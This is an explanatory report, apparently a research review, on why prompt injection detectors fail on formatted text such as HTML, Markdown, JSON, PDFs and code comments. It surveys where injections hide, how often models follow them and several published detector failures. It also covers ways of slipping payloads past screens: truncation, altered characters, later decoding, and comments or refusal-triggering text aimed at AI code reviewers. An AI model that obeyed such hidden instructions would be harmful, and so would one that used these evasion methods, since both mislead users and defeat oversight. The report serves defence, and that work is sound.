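# Formatting syntax as a blind spot for prompt injection detectors

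## What does a prompt injection detector read?

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction its operator or user did not give. A prompt injection detector is a second model, usually a much smaller one, that scores untrusted text for such instructions before the main model acts on it. Developers put detectors in front of chatbots and, increasingly, in front of agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools such as a web browser, an email search or a database lookup. Agents mostly read formatted text, such as web pages, tables, source code and records full of brackets and quotation marks, but developers trained many detectors on short prompts in ordinary prose. Researchers have begun to measure how many of the injections that detectors miss are due to this mismatch.

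Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, sorts injections by who the adversary is. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the hostile text is in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an inbound email or the output of a tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text. The injected instruction is the payload, and the place in the format that holds it is the carrier.

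### One stream of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, chunks of a few characters each. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as F(p‖d), where the application joins its prompt p and the outside data d end to end and runs the model F on the result. Whoever wrote d can put instructions in it.

Applications normally use delimiters to separate the trusted instruction from the untrusted data, as *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes. But the delimiters are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model has to have learned what they mean. David C contrasts this with SQL, the language of database queries, where a developer can use a parameterised query so that the database engine never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent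 mechanism and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) start from earlier work that named this missing separation as the root cause of prompt injection. In *ASIDE*, they try to build the separation into the model by giving data tokens a different internal representation.

Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside tool results, which helps, and advises developers to wrap outside text in JSON, a record format whose quoting rules mark exactly where a piece of text ends. A program that parses JSON follows those rules exactly, but for a language model the quotation marks are only a strong hint, and how well the hint works depends on the model's training. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, is therefore right that an agent cannot tell instructions from data by position alone. Detectors are the easiest remedy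 to adopt because they need no change to the agent or its model.

### One notice in five formats

Markup is the marks in a text that control how a program displays or organises it. Take a harmless notice about a library's opening hours. In HTML, the language of web pages, the source might look like this:

```html
<div class="notice" data-ref="417">
  <!-- updated by the front desk -->
  <p>The library closes at <strong>6 pm</strong> on Friday.</p>
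</div>
```

A visitor sees one sentence with "6 pm" in bold. The browser processes the text in angle brackets but doesn't display it. The second line is a comment, a note for other developers, and `class` and `data-ref` are attributes, settings attached to an element of the page. A model that receives the HTML gets all of this text, and the visible sentence makes up only about a quarter of the characters.

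Markdown is a lighter notation that people also write by hand:

```markdown
The library closes at **6 pm** on Friday.
```

On screen, "6 pm" still appears in bold, but the model now receives only the sentence and four asterisks. The comment and the attributes are gone, as any payload inside them would be.

The same notice as a row in a Markdown table:

```markdown
| Day    | Notice                      |
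| ------ | --------------------------- |
| Friday | The library closes at 6 pm. |
```

Here a person sees a grid, but the model receives vertical bars and dashes and must infer from the order of the bars that the sentence belongs under "Notice".

A code block asks for text to appear exactly as typed:

````markdown
```
The library closes at **6 pm** on Friday.
```
````

The reader sees the code block as a box of monospaced text, with the asterisks visible because other formatting doesn't work inside the block. The model receives the asterisks and also the rows of backticks that open and close the block.

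Programs mostly exchange records, often in JSON:

```json
{"source": "library_site", "notice": "The library closes at 6 pm on Friday.", "current": true}
```

Few people see this whole line, because an app displays only the value of `notice`, but an agent that calls the library's database may receive all of it. YAML stores the same kind of record but replaces most of the brackets with line breaks and indentation. AgentDojo and τ-bench, the two simulated test environments for agents that Liu used, return tool outputs as YAML and JSON respectively.

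Each of these formats can carry an injection in several places. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of web pages built around injections, most of which a deployed browser agent had encountered on live sites. It sorts the places that carry injections into eighteen types. Some are in plain view, such as a paragraph, a list item or a table cell. Others are normally invisible to a visitor, such as an HTML comment, a data attribute or a hidden form field.

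### From the page to the main model

Suppose a user asks an agent when the library closes. The agent calls a fetch tool, which downloads the page as HTML. What happens next depends on the product. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer's blog post about Anthropic's coding agent, describes a tool that converts the HTML to Markdown, cuts the result at 100 KB and has a small model answer a question about it. The fetch tool of Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, does something similar by default and keeps the full page out of the main agent's context, which is the text its model works from. With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can write code that filters a page before it reaches Claude's context.

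Conversion can happen even earlier. In February 2026 Cloudflare, whose network delivers pages for many websites, began offering agents Markdown versions of pages, converted before they leave its network. The motive is largely cost, because Markdown uses fewer tokens than HTML. A two-word heading takes about 3 tokens in Markdown and 12 to 15 in HTML, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare's own example, reported by Search Engine Journal, is a blog post that takes 16,180 tokens in HTML and 3,150 in Markdown.

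The four page views, or representations of a web page, are HTML, Markdown, screenshots and accessibility trees, which are outlines of a page's text, links and buttons that browsers build for screen readers. Chen and colleagues note that research agents use different views. MindAct works from filtered HTML, AgentOccam from accessibility trees and UI-TARS from screenshots. They also warn that converting a page from one view to another may remove or alter an injection. A detector placed before the conversion reads comments and attributes that the main model may never receive, while one placed after it reads what the main model reads.

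The detector returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1, which the application compares with a threshold. In the pipeline described in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), the application blocks inputs that score at or above the threshold and passes the rest to the main model. Many deployments keep a default threshold of 0.5. Biswas instead set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of a collection of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while the inputs changed.

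Small detectors also have short input limits. Prompt Guard 2, a pair of detectors from Meta, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them all. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which documents another popular detector, cuts the input off at 512 tokens. Ignoring differences in how models count tokens, a detector with that cutoff would read about 3% of the HTML version of Cloudflare's example post and 16% of the Markdown version. A detector that splits the text would scan 32 segments of the HTML or 7 of the Markdown. Scanning more segments gives a detector more chances to catch a payload, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

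Deployments differ in what they do with a flagged input. Liu describes two options, which are to drop the tool output or to stop the task and ask a human. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, ran Prompt Guard 2 on each new tool response and replaced the whole of any flagged response with a short notice that it had been omitted. Anthropic tells developers to return an error or a stripped summary, and to consider telling the user. In Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic instead passes the suspect content to the agent with a warning.

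If a deployment drops or blocks flagged tool outputs, a single false alarm can stop the user's whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line confirmation, and the detector PIGuard gives that line a score of 1.00. Even a modest error rate can therefore stop many tasks. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, the detector in Protect AI's model card, flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

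### Kinds of detector

The oldest kind, and the one that needs the least compute, is a small encoder classifier, a neural network that reads a passage and returns a label or a score without generating text. ProtectAI v2 (2024) is a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa model that Protect AI adapted for English prompts. The company reports 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) runs the detector through LLM Guard, a toolkit for securing applications, as an example of a practical safeguard. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It labels a string benign or malicious, but takes no separate input about where the string came from or what the user wanted.

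PIGuard belongs to the same family, with a little more attention to format. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, an earlier version of the PIGuard work, noticed that the public training data had few examples in formats such as CSV files. They had a language model write 435 extra injections in 17 formats, including HTML, Markdown, JSON and tables, to supplement more than 15,000 others.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to act as a detector. Liu gave two open models the user's request and one tool output, asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and scored the output by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The judge in Anthropic's guide returns only true or false, which is simpler to use but gives the developer no threshold to adjust.

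Judges can flag many harmless pages as injections. Chen and colleagues gave sixteen models a standard detection prompt. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score for catching injections and avoiding false alarms, but it still flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Anthropic's guide suggests for screening, flagged 67% to 71%. Anthropic's own prompt might do better, but a developer would want to check that before relying on it.

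Newer detectors learn from the kind of material they will screen. Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on pairs of web pages that are identical except for the injection, so that it could not rely on a page's topic or layout to detect one. One version reads HTML, Markdown or accessibility trees, and the other reads screenshots. The text version flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML. It costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. Horizon-Labs and Sheltron screen tool outputs. Horizon-Labs learned from documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Sheltron also accepts a tag identifying the text's source. In Liu's comparison, detectors worked on inputs that resembled their training data.

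### Measuring the detector and measuring the main model

Suppose a developer runs a detector on 200 harmless tool outputs and 50 injected ones. At the default threshold, it flags 12 of the harmless outputs, so its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 6%. If an agent reads ten outputs per task and false alarms occur independently, about 46% of harmless tasks will contain at least one false alarm.

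So the developer raises the threshold until the detector flags only 2 of the 200 harmless outputs. Of the 50 injected outputs, 20 still score above the new threshold, so the detection rate at 1% FPR is 40%. Liu prefers this measure because a working agent reads far more harmless outputs than injected ones. Liu also concedes that it slightly overstates detectors' performance, since the researcher picks the threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test, while a developer deploying the detector has to pick it in advance.

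AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random injected input above a random harmless one, so it needs no threshold. The developer's collection allows 50 × 200 = 10,000 such pairs. If the injected one has the higher score in 9,100 of them, the AUROC is 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold but a deployment uses only one, so a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.91 can still have a poor detection rate of 40%. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When Liu gave Sheltron the user's request as additional input, its AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while its detection rate at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

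FPR, detection rate and AUROC all measure the detector. Attack success rate (ASR) measures the main model, as the share of injected inputs on which that model follows the payload. If the developer switches the detector off, gives the 50 injected outputs to the main model and sees it follow 5 payloads, the ASR is 10%. A more resistant main model might lower that to 2% without changing the detector's three scores. An ASR measured with the detector switched on depends on both the detector and the main model, so a low figure could be due to either. Anthropic, writing about browser agents, calls even a 1% ASR a meaningful risk.

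To measure ASR, Biswas asked two small open models to summarise documents containing injections, counted how often they followed the injections, and subtracted how often they behaved the same way on clean documents. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models on the same pages, once as detectors and once as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 2%.

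## Where in pages and documents are injected instructions found?

Most of the injected instructions that researchers have counted on the open web are in parts of a page that visitors never see. The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one site). They added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet by numerical address and so reach servers that no other page links to.

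Running a detector on that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search returned 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches and kept 15,387. They reviewed matches in batches when the surrounding text and markup were the same, and one by one otherwise. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without this review because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there. In its own scan of Common Crawl, described in April 2026, Google also found that a simple search returned mostly educational material.

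The search found injections on only about 8 of every million Common Crawl pages. It found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to just 285 hosts. The true number must be higher, because the search could miss injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and it would miss any site that shows its payload only to AI agents.

### Counts by carrier

The table gives the counts from Khodayari and colleagues, pooled from all three sources.

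| Carrier | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 6,444 | 1,648 |
| Page elements | 4,608 | 3,276 | 330 |
| – `div` elements only | 2,851 | 1,581 | 102 |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 1,611 | 76 |
| Comments | 675 | 515 | 48 |
| – HTML comments only | 356 | 203 | 34 |
| – JavaScript comments only | 318 | 311 | 13 |
| Metadata | 221 | 96 | 68 |
| All carriers | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

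HTTP headers are short lines that a server sends before the page. The browser acts on them but doesn't display them. Most of the injections in headers were in invented ones with names like X-AI. Structured data is mostly JSON-LD, a block of JSON that describes a page to search engines. The `div` is HTML's general-purpose container, like the one around the library notice.

The first column counts every copy of an instruction, so a single site that repeats one line on every page can account for much of a row's total. The 2,851 injections in `div` elements came from 102 hosts, while one header, X-LLM, accounted for 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. Part of the lead for headers comes from the Censys and Shodan data. Headers contained about 45% of the injections in Common Crawl alone, compared with 51% in the pooled set.

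Khodayari and colleagues report that about 26% of injections in page bodies are in structured data, but they calculated that percentage from all 7,500 injections outside headers, including 284 in site-wide files such as sitemaps. The 221 injections in metadata consist of 213 in `meta` tags, which hold information about the page, and 8 in page titles.

The number of these injections that would reach a model depends on which parts of the page the fetch tool passes on. A tool that passes on only the HTML drops the headers, which contain half of the injections. If it then reduces the page to text, it normally also removes comments, structured data and `meta` tags. The main model, or a detector placed just before it, then receives at most the 4,608 injections in page elements, or 30% of the total.

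### How many are invisible?

Khodayari and colleagues counted the 10,779 injections (70%) in headers, comments, structured data and metadata as invisible, since browsers don't display those. To check whether the other 4,608, which were in page elements, were visible, they loaded each page in an automated copy of Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run, found the matched text and inspected how the browser had drawn it.

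By then, 1,583 of the injections were gone and another 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. Overall, 13,483 injections were invisible, about 88% of the total.

The most common way of hiding text was colour (2,397 cases), followed by covering it with another element (1,860) and placing it outside the visible part of the window (1,802). Many injections combined several methods. Only 281 relied on page settings that stop an element from displaying, which are probably the first thing a developer would check.

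Some of the text counted as invisible may still be legible. The colour test counted any text whose contrast with its background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Pale grey text on white can fall below that ratio and still be legible to someone who looks for it.

Visible payloads were much more common in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the company's monitoring data, the top delivery method was visible plain text (37.8%), followed by HTML attributes (just under 20%) and text hidden by the page's styling (16.9%). Khodayari and colleagues found that only 8% of injections were visible even among the page elements they could test, so the many header injections in their study don't explain the difference. A security company's monitoring probably picks up a different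 set of sites from a general web archive. Whatever the reason, a defence that looks only for hidden text would miss some live injections.

### Pranks, deterrents and a few scams

Many of the injections on live pages are crude. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the collection, and the most common, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts, is a request for random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classed 8,894 injections as attempts to disrupt or degrade an AI system, nearly all of them by making it produce junk. They classed 4,093 as attempts to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content, and 3,096 as attempts to expose automated visitors, for instance by instructing any AI that fills in a form to include a telltale phrase. Some injections fall into more than one class. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets or a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

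Site operators placed 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl portion. Another 18% were in job advertisements and other content that third parties post on a platform, and 2% were in user comments. So most of the collection comes from publishers in conflict with the companies that scrape their pages, and rather little comes from attackers who plant text on someone else's site. Hidden text addressed to AI isn't always hostile. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) also covers the hidden text that GitHub projects use to coordinate their own agents.

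Google found a similar mixture of pranks, search-engine promotion and deterrents, with a small number of unsophisticated attempts at theft or destruction. The malicious category, however, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Zscaler also documented two live scam campaigns, which were more serious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. Both had raised their search rankings and used styling to hide the instructions from human readers.

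These findings don't show what a detector would catch. A collection built by searching for well-known phrases probably contains too many easy cases, since those phrases are also common in detectors' training data. Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task, but this result is less informative than it looks because many of their search phrases were override phrases.

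### Do models follow hidden instructions?

In an early experiment, reported in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built 282 web pages. Half were clean, and half had an instruction hidden in one of eight places. They gave two models the HTML and visible text of each page, asked for a one-paragraph summary, and judged by hand whether the instruction had affected it. The instruction changed Llama 4 Scout's summary on 41 of the 140 injected pages they scored (29%) and Gemma 9B IT's on 22 (16%).

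| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `meta` tag | 17 | 6 |
| HTML comment | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent element | 10 | 9 |
| Script element | 2 | 0 |
| Undisplayed element, image description, screen-reader label or encoded attribute | 0 | 0 |

Verma and Yadav chose the hiding place for each page at random. If the pages were split evenly, each group had 17 or 18, and Llama 4 Scout followed nearly every instruction in a `meta` tag and none in an image description. One possible reason is that the `meta` tag they used normally holds a short description of the page, which a model would naturally draw on when writing a summary. With groups this small, the ranking of hiding places is only suggestive.

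Newer models were much better at resisting payloads from real sites. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct payloads from their collection and asked 13 models, including GPT-5.4, to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four versions, and the models followed the payload in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% for the raw server response with its headers. The smallest models, those with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8% of payloads in plain text.

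Khodayari and colleagues' explanation is that markup gives the model clues that an instruction is hidden, and stripping the markup makes the instruction look like part of the article. That seems plausible, but two features of the test make the comparison less clear. About 20% of the HTML runs and 26% of the raw-response runs ended in errors because the pages were too long for some models. Stripping a page to text also normally deletes comments and attributes, so some of the 100 payloads may never have reached the models in the text-only version. If so, the true rate for the rest would be above 3.9%.

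The drop from 29% or 16% to about 1% also can't be credited to the models alone, because Verma and Yadav wrote their own instructions, while the later test used whatever site owners had written. Newer models can still fail on other material, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Hidden text in PDFs

A PDF can hide text just as effectively as an HTML page, even though it has no HTML comments or `div` elements. Text extraction software collects characters regardless of their size or colour, so a sentence in tiny white type reaches the model with the rest of the text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden injections in PDFs, locates the weakness in this extraction step.

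In July 2026 a plaintiff representing himself in a Connecticut court filed documents with instructions in white 3-point type, telling any AI system that read them to side with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone working for the court noticed the pages had more white space than his other filings. The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems. The judge wrote that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, but still took away the man's right to file electronically, in what may be the first sanction of its kind in the United States, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). In a Brazilian case, the court's own AI flagged hidden text in a filing, and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to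 manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Researchers have also hidden instructions in manuscripts to influence peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists at least ten preprints containing variants of the same instruction to write a positive review.

The best source for a measured rate is a study of job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. The study's program first looked for text that was very small, close to the background colour or nearly blank when drawn on the page. It then used a language model to classify each such passage as a deliberate manipulation or an accident of formatting. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

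The true rate could be slightly below 1%, even though Zhang and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Their manual checks implied that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would lower the rate unless the program also missed a fair number of résumés with injected instructions.

In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions. This report does not count such text as prompt injection. Applicants were already hiding it in 2019, before language models were common in hiring, presumably to fool keyword searches. The shares that Zhang and colleagues give for each of their two datasets imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. The data did not include hiring decisions, so it is unknown whether those instructions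 helped any applicants.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. Prompt Guard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor, an LLM judge, caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but its precision was 0.9%, so it must have flagged nearly every résumé. Perhaps ten of the 100 contained an instruction for a detector to find, so Prompt Guard and PromptArmor did less badly than their counts suggest. The rest contained ordinary professional phrases, and a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one in the extracted text.

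## How have injections got past detectors in published cases?

In some published cases, the main model receives text that never reached the detector. In others, both receive the payload, but in a form that only the main model can read or that another program decodes after the detector has finished. In the rest, both receive the payload in plain text and the detector scores it as harmless. The table illustrates these failures with the library notice and a placeholder for the payload.

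| Failure | Detector receives | Main model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing text | The library closes at 6 pm. | The library closes at 6 pm. [PAYLOAD] |
| Unreadable form | The library closes at 6 pm. [DISGUISED PAYLOAD] | The library closes at 6 pm. [DISGUISED PAYLOAD] |
| Later decoding | The library closes at 6 pm. [ENCODED PAYLOAD] | The library closes at 6 pm. [PAYLOAD] |
| Misjudgement | The library closes at 6 pm. [PAYLOAD] | The library closes at 6 pm. [PAYLOAD] |

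### Text the detector never receives

The simplest reason detectors miss injections is a length limit, such as the 512-token cutoff in Protect AI's sample code. Long menus and scripts at the top of a page can use up that limit before the page's first sentence.

Splitting the text into segments lets the detector process every token, but it scores each segment separately. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that widely used detectors could miss prompts they caught at ordinary length when those prompts appeared in inputs much longer than the detectors can inspect at once.

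The detector and the main model can also receive different versions of the same page. If the detector scans only the page's text while the main model receives the server's raw response, the detector misses every injection in an HTTP header. Scanning the raw response and giving the main model only the text is safer, but it causes false alarms about text the main model never receives.

### Text the detector can't read

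Some characters look alike but are stored as different numbers, and others are invisible. A small detector trained on ordinary English may have seen few of the unusual ones, while a large model can often still work out what the text means. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six detection products against altered characters. They found that miss rates varied widely between products and fell sharply between two versions of one product.

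Encoded data can also get an injection past a detector, because a later program may decode it into readable text after the detector has checked it. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) tested a pipeline of this kind and found that the detector missed a payload it had caught in plain English. However, they had built the pipeline themselves, and a simple check blocked the attack.

### Plain text that the detector misjudges

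In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because of its wording, and the Markdown weakness was in a later filter on Copilot's answers.

According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw, that the flaw had not affected customers and that they did not need to do anything. The fix took about five months. Aim found the flaw in January, and Microsoft attempted a repair in April but discovered further problems in May.

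Detectors also misjudge rule files, which are documents, often in Markdown, that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. Developers download rule files that others have shared online. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 100 harmless rule files from public repositories and 100 malicious ones.

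| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged three of the 200 files, and all three were harmless. DataSentinel asks a small model to repeat a secret key after reading the file, and flags the file if the model fails. PIShield checks a Llama model's internal activity for signs of an injection while the model reads the file. PromptArmor, which used GPT-5 as its judge in this test, missed the fewest malicious files but flagged a third of the harmless ones.

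Wang and colleagues attribute PromptArmor's false alarms to the fact that rule files consist of instructions to an AI. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RouteGuard*, make the same point about skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. An instruction to an AI is out of place in a news article, but a harmless skill or rule file is full of them, so a malicious one doesn't stand out. This explanation has little to do with Markdown, but the rule-file test can't rule out an effect of formatting because it didn't include the same instructions without formatting.

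Prompt Guard 2's error rates would make it hard to use in practice. If one downloaded rule file in 100 were malicious, it would flag between five and six of every 100 files, and only about one in ten of the flagged files would be malicious. Raising its threshold to bring false alarms down to 1% would probably make it miss more than the 46% of malicious files it misses now.

### Comments addressed to AI reviewers

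The most detailed case involves both misjudgement and missing text. In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026) noticed a surge in scripts for tunnelling internet traffic among Workers, the small programs that customers run on its network. One script contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Comments don't affect what a program does, so their only purpose was to influence the reviewer.

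The reviewer in this case judges whether code is malicious and has no main model to protect, so it isn't strictly a prompt injection detector. Like one, though, it is a model that screens untrusted text, and the injection is carried in comments, which exist only because code has a place for notes to human readers.

Cloudflare's first test used short snippets of code. The comments mostly backfired, because most of the cheaper models were more likely to flag code that contained them. For a larger test, Cloudflare took 100 scripts that its production rules had confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing and a third for proxies. It tested 23 variants of each, with up to 1,000 comments scattered through the code in one of five languages, and asked the models to classify each variant as malicious or benign. It reports results for seven unnamed models, four fast and cheap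 and three flagships. The test took 18,400 calls, which matches eight models (100 × 23 × 8) rather than seven, so the pooled figures may include a model missing from the published results by model.

The table gives the share of the 100 scripts that each model flagged as malicious.

| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
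| Flagship 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Flagship 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty comments badly misled only one model, which had been the best of the seven without them. The other six changed by ten points or less, and Cloudflare gives no margins of error. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven flagged more scripts than they had without any. Cloudflare says this is because so much repetition looks suspicious in itself. The language of the comments also affected some models. At 1,000 comments, switching from English to Russian raised one model's detection rate from 68% to 82%.

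Cloudflare considers the comments' share of the file more important than their number. Pooled across models, detection was 67% with no added comments, 53% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 98% to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. It concludes that a few comments make a model more likely to judge the script benign, while a large volume of them makes the script easier to detect.

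File size could explain most of that pattern. With no added comments, the models flagged 94% of the 36 scripts under 100 KB, all 18 between 100 and 500 KB, about 70% of the 13 between 500 KB and 3 MB, and only 18% of the 33 above 3 MB. A handful of comments makes up less than 1% of a script mostly when the script is large, and the models flagged only about 51% of scripts above 100 KB even without added comments. Comments can most easily exceed a quarter of the file when the script is small, and the models already caught nearly all the small scripts. Cloudflare doesn't break down the comment-share results by file size, so the effect of the comments themselves remains unclear.

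The models failed on the largest scripts at least partly because they didn't receive all the text. Their input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could read a script above 3 MB whole, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 scripts to fit. Cloudflare also reports that even when the whole script fitted, models missed a few malicious lines among thousands of lines of ordinary library code. On the largest scripts, adding 20 comments lowered detection only from 18% to 12%.

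Some flagship models responded to 1,000 comments with garbled text or a refusal. A pipeline that blocks a script only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let the script through in those cases. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through JavaScript packages, which opened with text intended to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse the file. Gemini identified the malware in its chatbot, but a safety filter blocked its response through the API. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported the malware. Cohen advises developers never to count a refusal as a pass, and to send the file to other tools or a person instead.

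Cloudflare advises defenders to remove comments before a model reviews code and, when shortening a long script, to cut boilerplate and libraries before functional code. It also recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones, asking narrow questions such as whether a script is for phishing, and checking any claims of safety against what the code does. It doesn't report how much these measures improved detection.

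Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 samples of code with known security flaws, varying only the comments. Removing the comments made weaker models worse at finding the flaws, because the comments had supplied useful context. Misleading comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, Thornton wrote the comments in advance and didn't adapt them to each model. *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments adapted to the reviewer do mislead AI systems that look for such flaws.

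### Missing rates for ordinary use

Most of these cases show that an injection got past one version of a detector, which is weak evidence about the version a developer would install today. Microsoft has changed Copilot since EchoLeak, and outsiders can't repeat Cloudflare's test on the same models without knowing which ones it used. The malicious rule files all came from one attack method, so the same five detectors could do much better or worse against other methods.

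The cases also provide little evidence of how detectors handle ordinary inputs. All of Cloudflare's scripts were malicious or abusive, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Some tests do include harmless material, but in proportions that would never occur in deployment. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best detector overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. In some of the misses, a detector identified the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill, or classified it as harmless.

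Yang and colleagues also collected the audit results that ClawHub, a public site for sharing skills, had published for about 84,500 skills. One of its detectors, NVIDIA's skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of them. An earlier study they cite confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, so most of skillspector's warnings are probably false alarms. The audit results can't show how many malicious skills it missed. Estimating that would require checking a sample of the skills it passed.

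## Why do detectors trained on prompts fail on formatted text?

Detectors tend to work on text that resembles their training data, which for many of them was mostly chat prompts. The most direct evidence for this explanation is Liu's October 2026 comparison. It also measures how detectors treat the ordinary harmless text that agents read, which the published cases mostly don't. The results are more mixed than the explanation suggests. Much of the failure consists of false alarms, and some detectors with no known training on tool outputs handle them fairly well.

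### Replaying the correct tool calls

Measuring false alarms requires tool outputs that are known to be harmless. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and a Slack workspace. Liu ran these calls with a script instead of a language model, in an environment without attacks, and recorded what each tool returned. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks.

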